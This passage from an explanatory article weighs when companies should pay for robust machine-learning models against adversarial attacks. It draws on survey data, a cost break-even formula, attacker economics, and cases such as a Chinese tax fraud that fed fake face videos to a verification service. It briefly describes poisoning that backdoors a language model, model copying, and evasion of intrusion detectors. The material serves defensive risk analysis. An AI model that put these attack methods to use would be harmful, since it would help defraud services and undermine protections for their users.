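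| Working out general properties of the training data from the model's parameters | 4.8% |

Each of the six attacks was possible in at least one project (the table lists two versions of evasion). Most commonly, in 32.8% of projects, outsiders could only send inputs and see the answers. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access at all. A quarter of the participants skipped at least one of these questions, so the true shares may be higher. Participants who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders less access, perhaps because access depends more on what a product is for.

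Research papers often assume that attackers have more access than this. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. About 30% of the practitioners used no public data, and another 20% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources. At most 11% of them took between 10% and 30% from public sources, the range that most of the papers studied. Even when a project takes a fifth of its data from the web, one attacker doesn't control that fifth. But an attacker may need far less, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

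The papers and the projects also differed in the number of queries:

| Queries | Projects with this limit | Evasion papers needing this many | Copying papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 16% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 16% | – | – |

The attacks still matter even though few projects set their query limit in the range where most of them operate. An attack that needs 1,000 queries works wherever the limit is higher or absent, as it was in about 24% of the projects. The researchers advise against judging a model's security by settings that can change, such as a query limit. A group with thousands of accounts can also get around a per-account limit.

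The participants reported only the access they knew about. Most worked in Europe or North America, and the researchers did not send the survey to people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to public chatbots, which anyone can query.

### The break-even point

An attack may be possible but too rare to justify a robust model, which is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs and more expensive to train. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) compares these drawbacks with the losses from attacks.

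Suppose a normal model judges a share A of ordinary inputs correctly, and a robust one judges A − z correctly. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets ordinary inputs wrong. The average cost of errors per input is then

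normal model: c_n·(1 − p)·(1 − A) + c_a·p

robust model: c_n·(1 − p)·(1 − A + z) + c_a·p·(1 − A + z)

The robust model is cheaper when

c_a·p·(A − z) > c_n·(1 − p)·z

The left side is the value of the attacks it stops, and the right side is the cost of the extra mistakes it makes on ordinary inputs. If r is c_a divided by c_n, the largest accuracy loss worth accepting is

z = r·p·A / (1 − p + r·p)

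For a normal model that is 95% accurate, this gives the following limits in percentage points:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 50 | 87 |

The insurer with the mirrored photographs received 40 false claims among about 20,000 a month, so p was 0.2%. If its model is 95% accurate and every error costs $200, the insurer should give up at most 0.19 percentage points of accuracy for robustness. The fraudsters were taking $8,000 a month, and a robust model that lost more accuracy than this would cost the insurer more than it saved.

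The largest numbers in the table should be interpreted with common sense, because the formula compares two models and leaves out other options. A model that loses 48 points is right less than half the time, and a company in that position would do better to have people check every case.

Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building a robust model, but their simplest calculations assume that an ordinary error costs as much as a successful attack. They acknowledge that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude. If a bank lends to an honest customer who defaults, it may get some of the money back, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

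Training adds to the cost of robustness. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at anything from $40 to $100,000, and say that a robust one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. If D is the extra cost and the company uses the model N times before retraining it, the robust model pays when

N × [c_a·p·(A − z) − c_n·(1 − p)·z] > D

Suppose a company can train a normal model for $1,000 and a robust one for $100,000, so D is $99,000. The robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy, 1% of inputs are attacks, and every error costs $10. The robust model saves 4.5 cents per input and pays for itself after 2.2 million inputs. If a successful attack costs $100 instead, it pays for itself after about 111,000 inputs. If all errors cost $10 and the accuracy loss is a full percentage point, the robust model never recovers its extra cost.

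The paper's equation for this step mistakenly subtracts the cost of attacks that fool the robust model, which the first equation correctly adds. Raff and colleagues' 2023 version has the same minus sign. The result they state for equal costs, c_n = D/(A·p − z), where D is the extra training cost per input, follows from the correct sign.

A bigger weakness is the assumption that a robust model handles attacks as well as ordinary inputs. If it stops only a share s of attacks, the condition becomes c_a·p·s > c_n·(1 − p)·z. If the costs are equal, attacks make up 1% of inputs and s = 50%, the acceptable loss falls from 0.95 points to about 0.5.

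### Attackers respond to profit

The formula also treats p as fixed. Raff and colleagues estimated it by judgement for an average company. They put it near zero for poisoning and for attacks by people who know everything about a model, because anyone capable of these usually has easier options. Someone able to alter a medical scan undetected, for example, could more easily alter the patient's record. Raff and colleagues considered evasion by outsiders the most realistic threat and gave copying a low probability, partly because a thief could build a model instead. The accusations against Chinese developers in 2026 suggest that this last estimate is too low for the most valuable models.

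Economic research on cybercrime offers a way to predict p. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that large-scale attackers must profit on average. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. For the same reason, Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that protecting against every possible attack makes sense where security must be nearly perfect, but not where the threat is ordinary financial crime.

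Suppose a false claim earns a fraudster $200 and costs $15 to prepare. If the normal model accepts every false claim, the fraudster makes $185 on each. If a robust model accepts 6%, the average income per claim falls to $12, which is less than the preparation cost, so a rational fraudster gives up. The robust model then prevents all the attacks, even though it would reject only 94% of them. But if a claim costs only $5 to prepare, the fraudster still makes $7 on average and may submit many more claims to make up for the lower success rate.

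A low p, the share of inputs that are attacks, may also mean only that nobody has discovered the weakness yet. If people learn of it and attacks rise from 0.1% to 10% of inputs, the acceptable accuracy loss rises from 0.1 to 9.5 points, even with equal costs. A company should therefore estimate how many people would attack if they knew the attack worked.

In two recent mathematical models, attackers respond to the defence. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), once attacks cost enough, basic protection deters attackers and the defender buys nothing more. When attacks are cheap, paying for faster repairs as well as prevention cuts the expected time the system stays compromised from 0.79 to 0.30 units, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), by contrast, the more a defender invests in AI, the more an attacker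 can gain from AI that makes those defences less effective. Neither model measures how real attackers behave, but both show why p can change after a company improves its defences.

Replacing the model may not raise the attacker's costs. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) calculated the cheapest way to disguise phishing pages from several kinds of detector. The typical cost was the same for all of them, because the same cheap changes worked against each one. Doubling the cost of changes to a page's surface features doubled the typical cost of evasion. A company may therefore gain more by making the cheapest changes more expensive than by replacing the model.

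### A fraud that needed no adversarial example

One of the best-documented attacks on a deployed model targeted a Chinese government service that used facial recognition to verify people who issued tax invoices. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, Shanghai prosecutors said that a group bought personal information and high-definition photographs on the black market. The group used an app to turn the photographs into videos of the faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. A modified phone sent these videos to the service in place of the camera's picture. Once the videos passed the check, the group's shell company could issue fake invoices to clients.

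The attack was cheap. Caixin Global's *Investigation reveals your face worth just 7 cents to scammers in China* (2020) reports that software for animating photographs cost 35 yuan, or about $5. The fake invoices had a total face value of 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million). The fraudsters earned what clients paid for the invoices, and the state lost whatever tax the clients avoided. AVID, which reproduces the case from MITRE ATLAS, wrongly says that the fraudsters "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million", and Raff and colleagues also treat the face value as the proceeds.

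Even so, a successful attack on such a service can cost far more than an ordinary error. Suppose a wrongly rejected citizen has to visit an office, at a cost of $5, while a successful fraud costs $50,000. If only one check in 10,000 is fraudulent, then by the formula a robust model is worth using even if it loses 47 points of accuracy.

Spending money on a stronger model would have been a waste. The face in the video really did belong to the person whose identity the fraudsters were using, so even a perfect face recogniser would have matched it. The service's mistake was to trust that the video came from a live camera. A high c_a justifies spending money on security, but only on measures that stop the actual attack. Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints or, better, registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key.

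The method remained in use after that case. SecurityBrief reported in December 2025 that MITRE ATLAS had added a case in which a virtual camera got past mobile identity checks that ask users to move or gesture.

### Measures outside the model

Raff and colleagues recommend several other measures that don't change the model. To prevent poisoning, a company can attach a digital signature to each training example and its label. If someone later changes either, the signature no longer matches and the company can restore the original. This would help against an insider who alters stored data, but not against someone who publishes poisoned pages before the company collects them.

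A company can protect private training data with differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single record has much effect on the output. It can also keep a clean copy of its data offline and put hidden marks in the working copy. If a competitor's model shows signs of those marks, the company has evidence of theft.

A company can counter evasion by asking for a credit card before granting access, adding rules that don't depend on the model, or retraining often enough that old attacks stop working. These measures inconvenience honest users or take staff time, but they reduce the need for a robust model. If an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, a measure that reduces attacks from 1% to 0.1% of inputs lowers the largest accuracy loss worth accepting for a robust model from 8.7 points to 0.9.

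Random checks help a company estimate p. If reviewers examine n randomly chosen inputs and find no attack, the company can be 95% confident that p is below the value for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 300 inputs this is about 1%, and for 3,000 about 0.1%. Since a p of 1% can justify a large loss in accuracy when attacks do a lot of damage, 300 checks may not be enough to decide whether the stronger model is worth using. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise attacks.

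### Eight supposed attacks in the real world

Raff and colleagues examined eight cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, to see whether these measures would have been enough. They left out attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Tay, and added some well-known research.

| Case | Who was behind it | Remedy suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text added to malware to fool the antivirus program Cylance | People who reported the flaw | A robust model |
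| Copying a translation service | Academics | None needed |
| A face-recognition company's exposed data and code | People who reported the exposure | Offline storage and less detailed answers, then a robust model |
| A patterned sticker on a hat to avoid face recognition | Academics | Cropping the picture or having a person check it |
| Copying part of Proofpoint's spam filter to practise evasion | People who reported the flaw | None needed, because other layers still worked |
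| Fake tax invoices in China | Criminals | Registration in person and a cryptographic key |
| Copying Google's search results for Bing | Microsoft, according to Google, though Microsoft denied it | None needed |
| Sounds that fool a voice-recognition system | Academics | Accepting only registered devices |

Of these cases, only the tax fraud was clearly a crime. The Cylance case is the best argument for a robust model. The company sold its program to home users, so anyone could study a copy, and credit card checks and query limits can't prevent that.

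Some of the other verdicts are less convincing. Raff and colleagues consider copying a translation service pointless because it supports more than 100 languages, and copying every pair would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times. But a company that sells only English–German translation would need to copy only that pair. The selection also limits what the review can show about how often attacks happen. It leaves out the simple, human methods that phishers and chatbot users prefer, and criminals who succeed have no reason to report their attacks to a public catalogue.

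### The dispute over intrusion detection

Network intrusion detection systems monitor an organisation's network traffic for signs of a break-in. Many researchers have shown that gradient-based attacks can fool these systems in the laboratory. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a revision of a 2023 paper, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) doubt that attackers could do the same in practice.

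An outsider normally can't see the detector's verdicts and doesn't know which properties of the traffic it measures. Many of those properties depend on each other, so an attacker can't change one independently, as they could a pixel. The altered traffic also has to reach its destination and still do harm. An intruder with enough access to see the detector's verdicts could use trial and error, without needing gradients.

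elShehaby and Matrawy consider three approaches more feasible, but all have drawbacks. Attackers can add random bytes to their traffic without knowing anything about the detector, though this may make it easier to detect. They can look for indirect signs of the detector's reaction, such as response times, but this is slow and unreliable. Or they can practise on a substitute model, although the study that tried this gave the attacker half of the target's training data.

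They also tested whether frequent retraining would help. The attacks they computed made all three detectors much less accurate. After one day's retraining on new traffic, without any examples of the attacks, the detectors were again more than 90% accurate on the same altered inputs, and they remained so the next day. An attacker who could compute new gradients each day would not have to rely on these outdated inputs. Daily retraining also gives attackers a daily chance to poison the training data, which the experiment did not cover.

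Despite their doubts, the same researchers still study gradient attacks. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) call full access to a detector "highly unrealistic" but assume it as a worst case. They tested about 2,200 configurations. Fewer than 30% of the strongest attacks succeeded against a small network that used 30 of the 123 available measurements. More than half succeeded against larger networks of the same type, which had been trained on attacks and used all the measurements. That result is far from the break-even model's assumption that a robust model handles attacks almost as well as ordinary inputs.

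The small network was about 99.9% accurate on ordinary traffic and took about eight seconds to train, compared with over 30 for the largest ordinary one. If a robust network is almost as accurate as an ordinary one and takes no longer to train, it is worth using even when attacks are very rare. However, the researchers attribute part of the result to the network's gradient being hidden from the attack program, so an attack designed to get round this might succeed more often.

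### Preparing before attackers arrive

The strongest argument for acting early is that defences take time to develop. Raff and colleagues accept this argument. They expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in, and AI agents are already making the necessary skills easier to obtain. They therefore recommend that companies include robustness in their long-term plans. They give it higher priority for governments, banks and other valuable targets, and for companies whose models are used in many other firms' products.

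A company can train a robust model, measure how much accuracy it loses and how many attacks it stops, and keep it in reserve. The company then pays the training cost D but avoids the extra errors until attacks become common enough to justify them. This works for the insurer, which loses $200 on each false claim and can switch models after the first few hundred. It is a poor plan for a detector that protects a power station, where the first successful attack may do most of the damage.
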